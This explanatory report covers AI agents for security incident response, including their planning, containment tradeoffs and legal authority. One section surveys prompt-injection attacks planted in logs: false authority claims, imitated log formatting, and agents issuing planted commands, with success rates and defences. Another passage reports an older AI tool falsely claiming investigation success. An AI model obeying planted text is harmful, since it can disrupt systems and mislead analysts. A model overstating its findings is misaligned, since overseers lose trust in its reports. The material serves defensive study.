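Gao, Hammar and Li (2026), in *In-Context Autonomous Network Incident Response*, built an agent that plans this way. Its hidden state has six yes-or-no variables: whether the response has contained the attack, established its scope, preserved the evidence, removed the attacker, strengthened the system and restored service. The agent aims to get all six to "yes" in the shortest time.

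The agent uses a small language model with 14 billion parameters, which the researchers trained on 50,000 examples from incident logs. It plans in a loop:

1. It reads the logs and alerts, guesses the attacker's tactics and estimates the six answers.
2. It proposes three possible actions.
3. For each action, it simulates the rest of the recovery three times and averages the time taken.
4. It chooses the action with the shortest average and predicts which alerts should follow.
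5. If the actual alerts differ substantially from the prediction, it asks GPT-5.2 to revise the guess about the attacker's tactics, and then plans again.

Step 5 lets the agent find out that it has misunderstood the attack. If the agent expected isolation to end the suspicious traffic and then saw more of it, it would have a reason to reconsider. But removing this step made little difference in the tests, perhaps because most incidents needed only about five actions.

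On test examples, the model estimated all six answers correctly 98% of the time. It was much worse at predicting the alerts that ordinary activity produces, scoring 0.57 out of 1, compared with 0.74 to 0.88 for the most common attack patterns. A SOC needs to predict those ordinary alerts to tell a continuing attack from routine false alarms.

The agent recovered up to 23% faster than three general models: DeepSeek-R1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's o3. The comparison is weaker than it sounds because newer models have replaced all three and nobody carried out the plans on real systems. Each action counted as one unit of time, whether it blocked an address or rebuilt a server, and each action that GPT-5.2 classified as unnecessary added an extra unit. A plan that failed to reach full recovery counted as 20 units. All four systems failed about equally often, so the agent's advantage came mainly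 from more efficient plans.

Gao and colleagues also simplify the model by having the agent work from one estimate of the state at a time instead of keeping a probability for each possibility, so it never records a 9% chance that a silent computer is compromised. Its instructions let an answer change from no to yes but never back, so the agent cannot update its answer if it wrongly concludes that it has contained the attack or if the attacker returns.

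Planning is slow, too. A five-action plan took about 20 minutes on one high-end graphics processor, and more complicated networks would need larger simulations.

### Containing too little or too much

Suppose the agent has isolated one computer that is clearly compromised, and the ten silent ones remain. If it leaves them alone, there is a 61% chance that the attacker still controls at least one of them and now knows that someone has noticed. If it isolates all ten, it will on average cut off nine healthy computers along with one compromised one.

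Under the hypothetical costs given earlier, the agent should isolate all ten if they are laptops, because a 9% risk is well above the 1% threshold. If they are payment servers, the threshold is 71%, so the agent should leave them running and keep investigating, even though an attacker is probably on one of them.

If a response misses the attackers' way in, the organization can be attacked again. The Australian logistics company Toll Group suffered a ransomware attack in early 2020 and, according to *SherAgent*, failed to find out how the attackers had got in. In a second attack that May, attackers stole 200 gigabytes of data. *SherAgent* also found that some alerts at the internet company recurred for more than a week, which suggests that earlier responses had missed the attacker's way in or failed to close it.

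The email thieves also adapted quickly. By 19 June 2023 the State Department had identified six compromised accounts, and it then found that the thieves had accessed six more between 21 and 24 June. When Microsoft cancelled the stolen key, they almost immediately began sending phishing emails to get back into the same mailboxes.

In the Colonial Pipeline shutdown of 2021, people rather than an AI agent made the opposite error. Colonial carried nearly half the fuel used on the US East Coast. Its chief executive gave Congress the company's account in *Testimony of Joseph Blount* (Blount, 2021). Shortly before 5 a.m. on 7 May, an employee found a ransom note on a computer in the office network. Staff did not know where the attack had started or how far it had spread, and feared it would reach the separate network that controls the pipeline. By 6:10 they had shut down all 5,500 miles of pipeline.

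The company began returning the whole system to service on the evening of 12 May. Meanwhile, drivers panic-bought fuel and many filling stations ran out, according to *Threats to Critical Infrastructure* (2022), the record of a hearing that the Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs held a month after the attack.

Blount told Congress that the response had stopped the malware from spreading, which suggests that the pipeline's controls were uninfected when staff shut the pipeline down. Blount also called the shutdown "absolutely the right decision", and given what the staff knew, it may have been. An attacker in control of a fuel pipeline could do far more harm than a shutdown of several days. With reliable records of traffic between the two networks, staff might have seen that the pipeline could keep running.

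The shutdown also made it harder to see what was happening. While they could not see the control network, employees collected readings along the pipeline by hand. An agent that isolates a machine or a network can likewise lose the telemetry it needs to check whether the isolation worked.

### Which gaps can an organisation close?

More sensors help, especially if they fail for different reasons. A network sensor might also catch 60% of compromises, with failures that are independent of the first sensor's. If it raises no alert either, the risk that each silent computer is compromised falls from 9% to about 4%. For ten such computers, the risk that at least one is compromised falls from 61% to 32%.

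Collecting every record is expensive, so it makes sense to start with those that would settle the most important questions. *An Empirical Study of Observability Limits in Advanced Software Supply Chain Attacks* (2026) examined attacks that arrive through a supplier's software. In one scenario, the analysis identified only one of the four expected steps, the installation. If no log covers a step, better analysis of the other logs can't replace the missing record. In another scenario, the logs contained evidence of a download, but the study's detection rules missed it. Better rules could fix that at much lower cost than collecting more records.

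Better searching can also make up for some missing records. In one case that *SherAgent* describes, a program downloaded an archive containing what looked like a text file, which someone then renamed and ran as a script. The log had no record of the script running, so tools that followed the chain of events lost the trail. SherAgent found the renaming in the text of a command and traced the file back to its source. Across runs, it correctly identified how the attacker got in for 110 to 113 of 125 cases with missing logs.

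Asking someone is often the quickest way to get missing context. A phone call can establish whether the employee is on holiday, and the payment team can say whether it planned a migration. The agent should not ask through the suspect account, because the thief might answer. Organisations can also give the agent access to staff calendars, maintenance schedules and lists of system owners, but these help only while someone keeps them up to date. Colonial's attackers apparently came in through an old remote-access profile that the company did not intend to be in use. A login through that profile would have looked legitimate to an agent that didn't know this.

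An organisation cannot close every gap, because expired records cannot be recovered and staff cannot describe an intrusion they never noticed. An agent should then report that it doesn't know, but some agents do this badly. *SherAgent* reports a test on 25 cases, selected because the logs could not reveal how the attacker got in but the company's older AI tool had claimed to know. In three new runs, the older tool again claimed success in 17 to 22 of the 25 cases. The SherAgent tool, which has written criteria for a successful investigation and records a failure when it runs out of leads, claimed success in two or three.

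## Can an attacker make the agent act wrongly?

Attackers write part of what a security agent reads. When the thief signs in to the employee's laptop, the logs may record the usernames they try, the web addresses they request and the names of the files they create. The thief chooses all of these and can put a sentence meant for the agent in any of them. This is a form of prompt injection, the planting of text in material a model reads so that the model treats it as an instruction.

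A security agent can't skip suspicious records the way an email assistant can skip messages from strangers, because those are the records it has to examine. Planting instructions in them also takes an attacker almost no effort. *Poisoning the Watchtower* (Pandey and Bhujang, 2026) points out that a single web request can carry both an attack and text telling a model to disregard it. The sender needs no password. *LogJack* (Shah, 2026) notes that error messages usually repeat the input that caused the error, so almost any user of a web application can add a line to its logs. Decoys make planting instructions even easier, according to *Agentic Cloud Decoys* (Manivannan and Alharthi, 2026). A fake storage folder set up to attract intruders can also give them a place to leave text for the defender's agent to read.

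### Hiding an attack or provoking a false response

An attacker may want the agent to ignore a real attack, for example by closing the alert about the laptop, or to act against something legitimate, such as the payment server or the account of the only administrator on duty. *Explainable Autonomous Cyber Defense using Adversarial Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) includes both goals in its model of an attacker who can tamper with telemetry and may try to delay detection or "trigger false mitigation decisions". An agent that can only close alerts is useful mainly to an attacker who wants to hide. If the agent can also isolate machines, an attacker could use it to disrupt legitimate systems.

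Attackers could turn a defence against its owner long before language models existed. Some security tools automatically block any address that seems to be sending an attack, but the sender of a network packet can put someone else's address in the return field. An attacker can therefore make the tool block a customer or business partner by forging their address. A tool is safer if it blocks an address only after a connection has been completed, because the reply needed to complete it goes to the address's real owner, which makes forgery much harder. Rules that lock an account after several wrong passwords have a similar weakness, since anyone who knows the username can lock the owner out by entering wrong passwords.

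Those tools apply their rules correctly to false evidence, without following any instructions from the attacker. False evidence can also mislead an AI agent, and so can prompt injection. Even a model that never obeys planted instructions could still be misled by a forged record.

Deliberate deception also makes the earlier error-rate calculations unreliable. An agent that misjudges only 1 in 10,000 ordinary alerts may misjudge every alert designed to fool it, and the attacker can choose the server and the hour at which a mistake would do the most damage.

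### Persuading a model to overlook an attack

Pandey and Bhujang tested GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024, on three tasks: classifying a log entry as harmless or malicious, summarising it, and recommending a response. For each combination of task, attack method and defence, they generated 200 artificial log entries, 120 of them malicious. They then planted text in one field of each malicious entry.

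Direct orders to ignore earlier instructions never worked on classification and worked at most 15% of the time on the other tasks. Two subtler methods worked much more often. One falsely claimed to speak for someone in authority, such as a SOC administrator. The other imitated the log's formatting so that the entry seemed to end with a finished verdict. The table shows how often each succeeded without a defence and with the defence that had the best average result. That defence labelled the log fields as untrusted and limited the model to a few fixed answers.

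| Task | Method | No defence | Labels and fixed answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classify | False authority | 68% | 33% |
| Classify | Imitated formatting | 17% | 16% |
| Summarise | False authority | 49% | 24% |
| Summarise | Imitated formatting | 96% | 38% |
| Recommend a response | False authority | 34% | 20% |
| Recommend a response | Imitated formatting | 39% | 10% |

Across all the methods tested, the average success rate fell from 26.6% to 11.8%. These averages understate how effective the attacks are, because half of the combinations used methods that rarely or never worked, which a real attacker would drop. For the two methods in the table, the average fell from about 51% to about 24%.

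The misleading summaries are the most worrying result. Almost all of them left the attack out or played it down without explicitly calling the entry benign, so a program that checked only for the word "benign" would have missed them. An analyst who reads such a summary before approving an action is misled as well as the model.

The planted text seems to have caused these failures. A fourth method, which added text made to look encoded, did not succeed on any task, so the model could evidently handle the same kinds of entries when the added text didn't affect it. But the model had no tools, so the study can't show what an agent would have done next.

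### Steering an agent that can act

Barnes planted text in OpenSec's simulated incidents, where agents have working containment tools and often use them on the wrong targets. Crude orders changed the agents' actions in 0% to 7% of cases, depending on the model. More elaborate text, with several steps or more than one language, changed them in 0% to 10%. Plausible text written to fit the incident was the most effective, at 15% to 25%.

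GPT-5.2 was the most susceptible to the plausible text, at 25%, followed by Claude Sonnet 4.5 at 20%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 took containment actions in the fewest episodes of the four models, so acting less often did not obviously protect it.

Barnes counted an agent as manipulated whenever it called a tool using a name or other detail that appeared only in the planted text. This would include an agent that searched the logs for a planted domain just to check it, but not one that the text persuaded to do nothing. The percentages therefore don't measure how often agents carried out wrongful isolations.

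Shah's experiment comes closer to showing that agents obey planted commands. Eight models investigated faults in a cloud system and could issue commands to fix them, which the test software intercepted. Shah planted commands in 32 logs and similar records and ran each case five times. Llama 3.3 70B issued the planted command word for word in 86.2% of trials, Claude Opus 4.6 in 8.8% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in none.

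Planted text still affected Sonnet 4.6, which issued risky commands of its own in 31 of 160 trials with planted text but in none of 50 trials with clean records. Opus 4.6 flagged the planted text in 80% of trials but sometimes obeyed it anyway. When Shah told the models to report their findings and fix nothing, seven of the eight issued the planted command in fewer than 2% of trials. Llama still did so in 30%, which is a good reason to take the tools away from an agent that is only supposed to advise.

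### How newer models compare

Companies report much lower rates for their recent models. According to OpenAI's figures in TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026), about 0.05% of attacks typed directly into the chat succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol, as did 3.77% of those hidden in content that an agent processed. Attacks hidden in telemetry are of the second kind. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser based prompt injection* reports that Anthropic found no successful attacks on Opus 5 as a browser agent in 129 scenarios. In a more general test by the security company Gray Swan, attackers who had 15 attempts succeeded 2.0% of the time against Opus 5, down from 5.5% against Opus 4.8.

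A low success rate per attempt is less reassuring in a SOC than elsewhere, because attackers can write thousands of log entries. If each attempt had an independent 3.77% chance of success, 18 attempts would give an attacker an even chance of succeeding at least once. Real attempts are not independent, because a model that rejects one version of a text will probably reject close copies.

A patient attacker would vary the text. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, 2026), from Google DeepMind, measures how much that helps. In each of 100 scenarios, 16 AI agents shared notes and together made up to 320 attempts to get the target model to make a particular tool call unrelated to its task. Gemini 4 Argon, the most resistant of the seven models tested, resisted every attempt in 66 scenarios. The other six each did so in between 1 and 10.

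Better models are harder to manipulate, but they are also better at manipulating other models. With 150 attempts per scenario, attacking agents running on the smaller Gemini 3.8 Flash almost never succeeded against Gemini 4 Argon, while those running on Gemini 4 Argon itself succeeded in 13% of scenarios.

A SOC should do better than these figures suggest. The test gave attackers a score after each attempt, which a SOC's agent doesn't do, and Kurakin and colleagues switched off Google's protections outside the model. The tool calls in the test were also harmless, so the models had little reason to refuse them. But attackers can buy access to the same commercial model and practise on it, though without the SOC's instructions and data.

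More capable models are not reliably more resistant to attack. *INFUSE* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 models as general command-line agents and found attack success rates from 3.2% to 41.9%, which correlated only weakly with the models' scores on a test of general knowledge and reasoning. None of these tests used a SOC's logs, so they are only indirect evidence of how the newest models would handle poisoned telemetry.

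### Filtering out the evidence

Shah found that commercial filters, which are meant to remove planted text before the model sees it, mostly failed to recognise it in logs. Microsoft's filter caught 1 of the 32 planted texts and Google's caught none, although both recognised the same texts when they weren't formatted as logs. Timestamps and service names apparently made the commands look routine.

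Dai and Guerra-Manzanares (2026) showed in *StateFence* that a more aggressive filter causes the opposite problem. They tested Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4 Fast and Qwen3-32B, which are newer than GPT-4o mini but no longer the newest. Each model handled 64 poisoned cases for each of four tasks. One task was to list the indicators of compromise, meaning the addresses, domains and file fingerprints that identify an attack. A SOC uses these to decide what to block and where else to look.

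| Treatment of the evidence | Indicators recovered, average of four models |
|---|---|
| No filter | 89% |
| Broad filter | 58.8% |
| Filter that preserves evidence | 96.9% |

The broad filter deleted whole lines that looked like instructions, which could also remove indicators. For this task, it was worse than no defence. The better method first searches the original records for anything shaped like an address, domain or fingerprint and saves it with a note of its source. The model gets that list separately from the filtered text. This method can still lose an indicator in an unfamiliar format.

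Filtering also hurt judgements of severity. Without a defence, the four models misjudged between 27% and 56% of the poisoned cases. Removing the suspicious text alone raised that to between 41% and 73%, probably because it also removed useful context. The models misjudged some clean cases too, so manipulation did not cause all of the errors. Poisoning turned a correct verdict into a wrong one in 19% to 25% of cases.

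StateFence, the complete system, reduced the errors to between 5% and 13%, but the improvement came mostly from handwritten rules. One sets the severity to critical when the evidence mentions a global administrator, an impossible journey between two logins and certain signs of account access. Rules this specific work well on the scenarios they were written for but don't protect against attacks that match none of them. The test of attacks designed around StateFence's defences had only 12 cases and did not let the attacker retry after a failure.

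### Trust labels and independent evidence

Another defence is to keep the text but tell the model which parts to distrust. In Pandey and Bhujang's experiment, labelling the fields reduced the attacks' average success rate from 26.6% to 17.3%. *NetInjectBench* (Shayoni, Shoaib and colleagues, 2026) tested a similar defence on agents that manage networks, with fake approvals and fake emergencies planted in tickets and logs. Three small, older models took an unsafe action in 82.5% of attacks. Marking the planted material as untrusted cut this to 18.3%, but the remaining rate varied by model, from 1% for Llama 3.1 8B to 49% for Qwen2.5 7B.

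OpenSec's records also carry trust labels, but Barnes did not measure their effect on manipulation. During development, Barnes noticed that models were less willing to contain anything when the records lacked realistic labels and sources. Labels may therefore make an agent more willing to act, as well as more careful.

One label per log is too coarse, because a single record can mix reliable and unreliable fields. Manivannan and Alharthi propose separating the fields the cloud provider records itself, such as the credential used, from those the user supplies, such as a file name. Their prototype groups events into sessions using only the provider's fields, but it does not yet isolate the user's text before the model reads it.

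Shayoni and colleagues got their best result when a separate program, rather than the model, checked each proposed change against the official approval records and ignored any approval mentioned in a ticket or log. No unsafe action got through in 240 attacks, and all 30 approved changes still went ahead. The method assumes that the attacker can't alter the approval records. It also offers little help to an organisation that wants its agent to contain attacks without approval, because there would be no approval to look up.

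Such an organisation could require independent evidence instead. StateFence requires an agent to cite at least two sources before isolating a computer or blocking an address. But it only counts the sources, without checking that they support the action or that an attacker didn't write both. A single web request might leave a line in both the firewall's log and the server's, and these would count as two sources.

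Truly separate sources are harder to fake, but forging one kind of record can still do damage. *HunterAgent* describes a tool that reconstructs attacks by comparing several kinds of telemetry. When the researchers added forged network records equal to 5% of a computer's daily total, the share of the tool's reconstructed steps that were correct fell from 90.4% to 81.7%. The tool still found nearly as many of the real steps, but the forgery mainly added false ones, which is what an attacker trying to get a healthy machine isolated would want.

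### When nothing in the evidence is false

A final check before an action runs can limit what a deceived agent does. *PocketAgents* (2026) describes a design in which the agent can request only actions from a fixed list, and only against targets that appear in the telemetry. This stops the agent from isolating a machine that appears only in text an attacker planted. But an attacker who connects to a real payment server could still trick the agent into isolating it, because the server would then appear in genuine records.

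The thief could go further and attack the payment server as noisily as possible, hoping the agent will shut the server down. The EDR software, the firewall and the server's own logs would all correctly show an attack under way. Filters, labels and a second source can't help, because the attacker has planted no instructions and forged no records. The outcome depends on whether the agent compares the damage from the attack with the damage from the outage, and an attacker who wants the outage will try to make the attack look like the greater danger.

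## Who can authorise an agent to act on a system?

An agent needs permission to shut down a payment server, even when shutting it down is the right decision. Permission comes from whoever controls the system, usually its owner, and reaches the agent through a chain of people who can each pass on only the authority they have. For example, a company's leadership gives the head of security authority over certain machines, the head of security gives part of that authority to the SOC, and the SOC gives part of it to the agent.

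The agent's passwords don't reliably show what it is authorised to do. An administrator password may work on a supplier's server as well as the company's own, and an attacker may persuade the agent to use it by planting text, but neither the password nor the text gives the agent authority to act on the supplier's server. In the laptop case, who can authorise the agent depends on the machine.

| Action | Who can authorise it |
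|---|---|
| Isolate the company's laptop | The company |
| Wipe the employee's own phone | The employee, usually by accepting the company's terms for using it at work |
| Disable the employee's account with a cloud service | The company, if it controls the account |
| Isolate a server that a hired SOC watches | The customer that controls the server |
| Block the foreign address at the company's firewall | The company |
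| Shut down the computer behind that address | That computer's owner, or a government with the legal power to act |

### Systems the organisation controls

A company has wide freedom over its own computers, so the practical problem is deciding who may use that freedom outside working hours. When Colonial Pipeline found the ransom note in 2021, a control centre supervisor ordered the shutdown of the pipeline, according to Blount's testimony. The supervisor did not have to consult the chief executive first. An organisation can authorise an agent in much the same way, by deciding beforehand which machines the agent may isolate and on what grounds.

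It is often unclear where a company's control ends, for example when employees read work email on their own phones. In 2014 a federal court in Texas rejected a hacking claim from a former employee whose company had wiped his personal iPhone, but only because he had not shown the kind of loss that the law covers. The ruling did not establish that the company had a right to wipe the phone.

Online services are another grey area, because the user controls an account and the provider controls the computers behind it. In *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), a US appeals court ruled that users' permission was no longer enough for a company to enter their Facebook accounts once Facebook had told it to stop. In March 2026, a federal judge used similar reasoning to grant Amazon a preliminary order against a shopping agent made by the AI company Perplexity, but an appeals court soon put the order on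 hold. A SOC's agent could face the same objection if it used an employee's account to log in to a supplier's website and look for signs of theft.

### What US law forbids and permits

The main US law against hacking is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), in Title 18 of the U.S. Code. It forbids accessing a computer without authorisation, and sending a command that intentionally causes damage without authorisation. It defines damage as any impairment to the integrity or availability of data, a program, a system or information. Isolating a computer makes it unavailable to the people who use it over the network, so an isolation command that is routine on a company's own server could be a crime on someone else's.

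The CFAA covers almost any computer connected to the internet, including computers abroad whose use affects US commerce. A first offence of intentional damage can bring up to ten years in prison if, for example, it costs the victims at least $5,000 within a year or damages ten or more computers, and an agent could isolate that many in a few seconds.

If an agent isolated a supplier's server because an outdated list showed it as the company's own, prosecutors would struggle to prove that anyone intended to damage a computer without authorisation. The company's defence would be weaker if it knew the list was wrong and left the agent running.

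The law is less clear when an agent breaks its own organisation's rules. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court ruled that a police officer had not exceeded his authorised access when he took money to look up a licence plate in a database he was entitled to use, even though his purpose was improper. The Court left open whether a limit counts if it exists only in a contract or policy. A SOC that wants to keep its agent off the payment server should therefore withhold the password instead of relying on a written instruction.

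The CFAA mostly describes what people may not do, while the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 (called "CISA 2015" in the US, but separate from the agency CISA) explicitly permits companies to defend themselves. The U.S. Code's *Authorizations for preventing, detecting, analyzing, and mitigating cybersecurity threats* allows a private company to monitor its own systems and operate a "defensive measure" on them, whatever other laws provide. The company may do the same on another organisation's systems only with that organisation's written consent.

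The Act defines a defensive measure as an action, device, technique or other measure that detects, prevents or mitigates a known or suspected threat or vulnerability. Because a suspected threat is enough, an agent's permission to act doesn't depend on the suspicion being right. But the definition excludes anything that destroys, disables, substantially harms or gives unauthorised access to a system whose owner has not consented. It therefore covers blocking the foreign address at the firewall but not crashing the computer behind it.

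The Act also protects companies from lawsuits over monitoring and over sharing information about threats. It has no equivalent protection for defensive measures, so a company that isolates the wrong machine may face a claim even if it had permission to act.

### Is the 2015 Act still in force?

As of early December 2026 the Act is still in force, but only under a temporary extension. Its original ten-year term ended at the end of September 2025, and Congress has since renewed it through temporary extensions with gaps between them. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, records one lapse at the end of January 2026 and a renewal in early February. *Business groups mount fresh campaign for long-term renewal of information sharing law* (Starks, 2026) reports that the current extension expires on 11 December. *Major cyber info-sharing law would get a brief reprieve* (Matishak, 2026) reports that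 on 8 December the House introduced a bill to fund the government until 19 March that would also extend the Act again.

Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026) explains that Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the responsible committee, refuses a long renewal of the Act unless it limits how officials may pressure social media companies. The delay has little to do with defensive measures. The House version of the annual defence bill would renew the Act for ten years, but the Senate version would not.

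A lapse of the 2015 Act would not make it illegal for a company to isolate its own laptop, because the CFAA doesn't forbid owners from controlling their own computers. The legality of monitoring would become less certain, because federal wiretapping law restricts the interception of communications and the company would have to rely on that law's exceptions, such as users' consent. Michael Daniel, who leads an alliance of companies that share threat information, told Roll Call that there had not been "too much change" in sharing so far, though the uncertainty may have discouraged newcomers.

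### Systems that belong to a customer

An outside SOC doesn't own the computers its agent works on, so the agent's authority has to come from the SOC's contract with the customer. Sophos, a security company, has let customers choose whether its analysts ask before containing a threat or act first and report afterwards. A customer that chooses the second option approves containment in advance.

Such approval covers only what the customer could have done itself. A hospital can let its provider isolate the hospital's own servers, but if it rents a scanner from a manufacturer that keeps control of the software, the provider also needs the manufacturer's agreement to isolate the scanner. Network maps seldom show who owns or leases each machine, so an agent can exceed its authority without any sign that it has done so.

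Contracts written for human analysts may not cover an agent's actions. A customer that agreed to let "qualified analysts" isolate computers has arguably not agreed to let software do so unsupervised. A contract can avoid this dispute by listing the actions the agent may take, the machines it may not act on, and the people who can withdraw its authority at short notice.

The provider may also send the customer's telemetry to the company that runs the language model. Telemetry contains a lot of personal data, including names, addresses and login times. In the EU, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires a firm that handles personal data for a customer to get the customer's authorisation before it brings in another firm to handle that data. The customer may therefore have to approve the company that runs the model before the agent reads its first alert.

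### The British version of the rule

The UK's Computer Misuse Act 1990 states the principle more directly than US law does. An act on a computer is unauthorised unless the person doing it is responsible for the computer and entitled to decide whether the act may be done, or has consent from someone who is. Unauthorised access is an offence. Intentionally or recklessly impairing a computer's operation through an unauthorised act is a separate offence, with a maximum sentence of ten years in prison.

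Both offences require the person to know that the act is unauthorised, which protects a SOC that sincerely believed a server belonged to its customer. But the Act has no general defence for people who were trying to stop an attack. Security researchers have campaigned for a defence for years, and Dan Jarvis, then the security minister, said in December 2025 that the government was working on one for people who find and report software flaws. That defence would not cover an agent that shuts down a stranger's machine.

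The British Act also has no equivalent to the American list of permitted defensive measures. The difference is small in practice, because an organisation can consent to almost anything on its own systems and both countries prohibit acting on a stranger's systems.

### Attackers' systems

Suppose the agent traces the stolen payment data to a server abroad and finds that it could log in and delete the files. In *Best Practices for Victim Response and Reporting of Cyber Incidents* (2015), the US Department of Justice advised victims not to access or damage a system that appears to be involved because, "[r]egardless of motive, doing so is likely illegal" (quoted in WilmerHale, *Department of Justice Issues Best Practices Guidance on Cyber Incidents*).

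The case for changing the law is easy to understand, because the law seems to favour criminals when it forbids a company to pursue intruders beyond its own network. Attackers often work from countries whose police will not help, and stolen data may stay on one server for only a short time. Companies own most of the infrastructure under attack and often see an attack long before any official does.

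A company that hacks back may hit a computer that belongs to another victim. JD Supra's *The DOJ's Cyber Incident Best Practices* gives this as the reason not to do it, and the situation is common. In the Volt Typhoon campaign, for example, Chinese state hackers hid behind hundreds of hijacked routers in American homes and small businesses. A company that counterattacked the visible source of the intrusion would have broken someone's router without affecting the hackers.

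An AI agent makes this worse because an attacker who can plant false records could choose whom the agent attacks, and the target might be a hospital or a foreign ministry. Retaliation against a foreign government's server could also start a dispute that no company is in a position to manage. Speed is a good reason to let an agent isolate a laptop, but a much weaker reason to let it retaliate, because identifying the right target takes time.

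The US government has nevertheless moved towards allowing some private action. In July, Waterman (2026) reported in *American Hackers-for-Hire Proposal Sparks Heavy Criticism* that a Senate committee had approved a pilot programme for private-sector hacking. A 2025 House bill would revive letters of marque for use against cybercriminals. Governments once gave these licences to private ships to attack enemies.

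On 12 August 2026, President Trump issued a memorandum telling officials to set up a programme in which vetted companies may spy on or disrupt foreign criminal groups' computers on the government's behalf (Cooley, *New Federal Program Deputizes Private Companies to ‘Hack Back’*, 2026). The programme's directors, from the Departments of Justice and Homeland Security, must approve each operation. A company must stop if it goes outside the approved scope, for instance by hitting a computer in the United States. It must also put up at least $1 million, which it loses if it breaks its agreement.

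These rules exclude the kind of autonomy people usually associate with AI agents. An agent that found an attacker's server could not lawfully disable it under the programme until both departments had agreed. Companies outside the programme gain no new rights.

Even participants face legal risk. The CFAA exempts lawfully authorised activity by law enforcement agencies, but Cooley considers it unclear how far the exemption covers companies working for them. An American contract also cannot authorise anyone to enter a computer in another country, where local hacking laws still apply. CSIS's *The Presidential Memo on Combating Transnational Cybercrime* (2026) argues that the memorandum lacks details that will determine whether the effort succeeds.

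### Clean-ups by governments

Governments already act on private computers without asking the owners. In April 2021 a federal court in Texas let the FBI remove web shells, small programs that give an intruder remote control, from hundreds of hacked Microsoft Exchange email servers in the United States. The FBI sent each web shell a command to delete itself. The agency did not fix the flaw that had let the intruders in or search for other malware, so an owner who relied on the FBI's work could have been hacked again.

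The legal basis is a 2016 change to the rules on search warrants, which lets a judge issue a single warrant for remote searches of damaged computers in five or more judicial districts. Investigators previously needed a separate warrant in each district.

A later operation shows how cautious such action can be. By January 2025 the FBI had deleted PlugX, a spying program used by Chinese state hackers, from about 4,258 American computers. French police and the security company Sekoia had found a command that made PlugX remove itself. The FBI first tested that the command would not disturb anything else on the machines, and obtained nine warrants over about five months. The operation worked, but that process would be too slow to stop a thief who is copying payment records.

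Companies can also go to court themselves. In May 2025 Microsoft used a US court order in an operation that seized or blocked about 2,300 web domains behind Lumma, a program that steals passwords. The companies that run the domain system carry out the order, so nobody has to break into a computer to disrupt the attackers.

Japan's active cyber defence law, which parliament passed in May 2025, gives the government a broader power. Specially appointed police officers can enter and disable servers that attackers are using, including servers abroad, and the Self-Defense Forces can do so in the most serious cases. Officials normally need approval from an independent commission first, though in an emergency they can act and report afterwards. The government set 1 October 2026 as the start date. The law gives these powers to officials, so a Japanese company's agent still has no right to enter an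 attacker's server.

### Employees and other people on the network

A company that owns a computer has only limited rights over the people who use it. The telemetry an agent reads shows when people work, whom they write to and which sites they visit. Under the GDPR's preamble, network security is a legitimate reason to process personal data, but only as far as the processing is necessary and proportionate.

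Employees also have a right to know about monitoring. In *Bărbulescu v. Romania* (2017), the European Court of Human Rights ruled for an engineer whose employer had read his private messages on a work account. Romania's courts had not established whether the company had told him beforehand how far the monitoring would go. In Germany, a works council, which represents employees, has a say in the use of any technology that can monitor their behaviour or performance, so a company may need the council's agreement before switching the agent on, even if it owns every laptop.

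When an agent acts on what the telemetry shows, Article 22 of the GDPR can also apply. It gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. There are exceptions if the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, if a law authorises it or if the person explicitly consents. The preamble mentions the security of a service as something such a law might cover, but a company that wants to use the legal exception for security needs a law that authorises the decision.

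Isolating the holidaymaker's laptop for an hour almost certainly falls short of this threshold. A longer lockout could reach it if the person loses pay or a job, or can't get at their money. In a case brought by Uber drivers, an Amsterdam court found in 2021 that an automatic, temporary block on a driver's account during an investigation was not serious enough. In 2023 a Dutch appeals court found that Article 22 covered Uber's decisions to permanently deactivate drivers' accounts for suspected fraud, because the human involvement was little more than symbolic.

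Requiring human approval therefore doesn't automatically solve the problem. In a related case about SCHUFA, a German credit-rating company, the EU's highest court held in 2023 that calculating a credit score is itself an automated decision if the lender relies heavily on the score. If an analyst approves every lockout an agent suggests without looking at the evidence, the analyst's employer might be in the same legal position as if nobody had approved the lockouts.

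A sensible arrangement is to let the agent impose a short lockout and have a person decide whether to extend it or accuse anyone of wrongdoing. UK law has become more permissive. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 allows most significant automated decisions as long as people can learn about the decision, contest it and get a person to intervene. Stricter rules apply to sensitive data such as health records.

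### Hospitals and industrial plants

Safety rules limit what even a system's owner may authorise when a wrong action could injure someone. US health privacy rules require hospitals and other providers to have a procedure for reaching patients' electronic records in an emergency. If an agent locks a doctor's account because of a strange login, the doctor still needs another way to check a patient's allergies. A hospital that gave its agent power over every account, including the emergency ones, could break this requirement.

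Industrial plants have a similar principle. IEC 62443-3-3, an international security standard for control systems, requires that accounts needed for essential functions never be locked out, even temporarily, which is the opposite of normal office practice. The standard binds a plant only if a regulator, customer or contract requires it. Even where it isn't binding, an agent's decision to lock out an operator during a pressure alarm would be hard to defend.

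In response to the Colonial Pipeline attack, the US Transportation Security Administration, which oversees pipeline security, ordered major pipeline operators to separate their networks so that the pipeline can keep running safely when the office network is compromised. The separation makes autonomous containment easier to justify on the office network, because cutting off an office computer should no longer interrupt the flow of fuel.

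### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act requires human oversight of "high-risk" AI systems. The people overseeing such a system must be able to understand its limits, guard against over-reliance, override its output and stop it. The oversight must be proportionate to the risk and to the system's autonomy. The Act has no general requirement that a person approve each action, so an agent that acts autonomously while someone monitors it and can stop it could comply.

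Most SOC agents probably aren't high-risk. The high-risk list includes safety components used to run critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, and supplies of water, gas, heating and electricity. According to the Act's preamble, components used solely for cybersecurity should not count as safety components. Its examples of safety components are water pressure monitors and fire alarm controls in data centres.

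The exclusion covers only agents used "solely" for cybersecurity, so it would not cover one that defends a power company's network and also balances the load on the grid. Even an agent used only for security could endanger people by isolating the wrong control computer, which is close to how the Act defines a safety component. Because the exclusion appears in the preamble, which guides the interpretation of the Act but is not binding, a court might not treat it as absolute.

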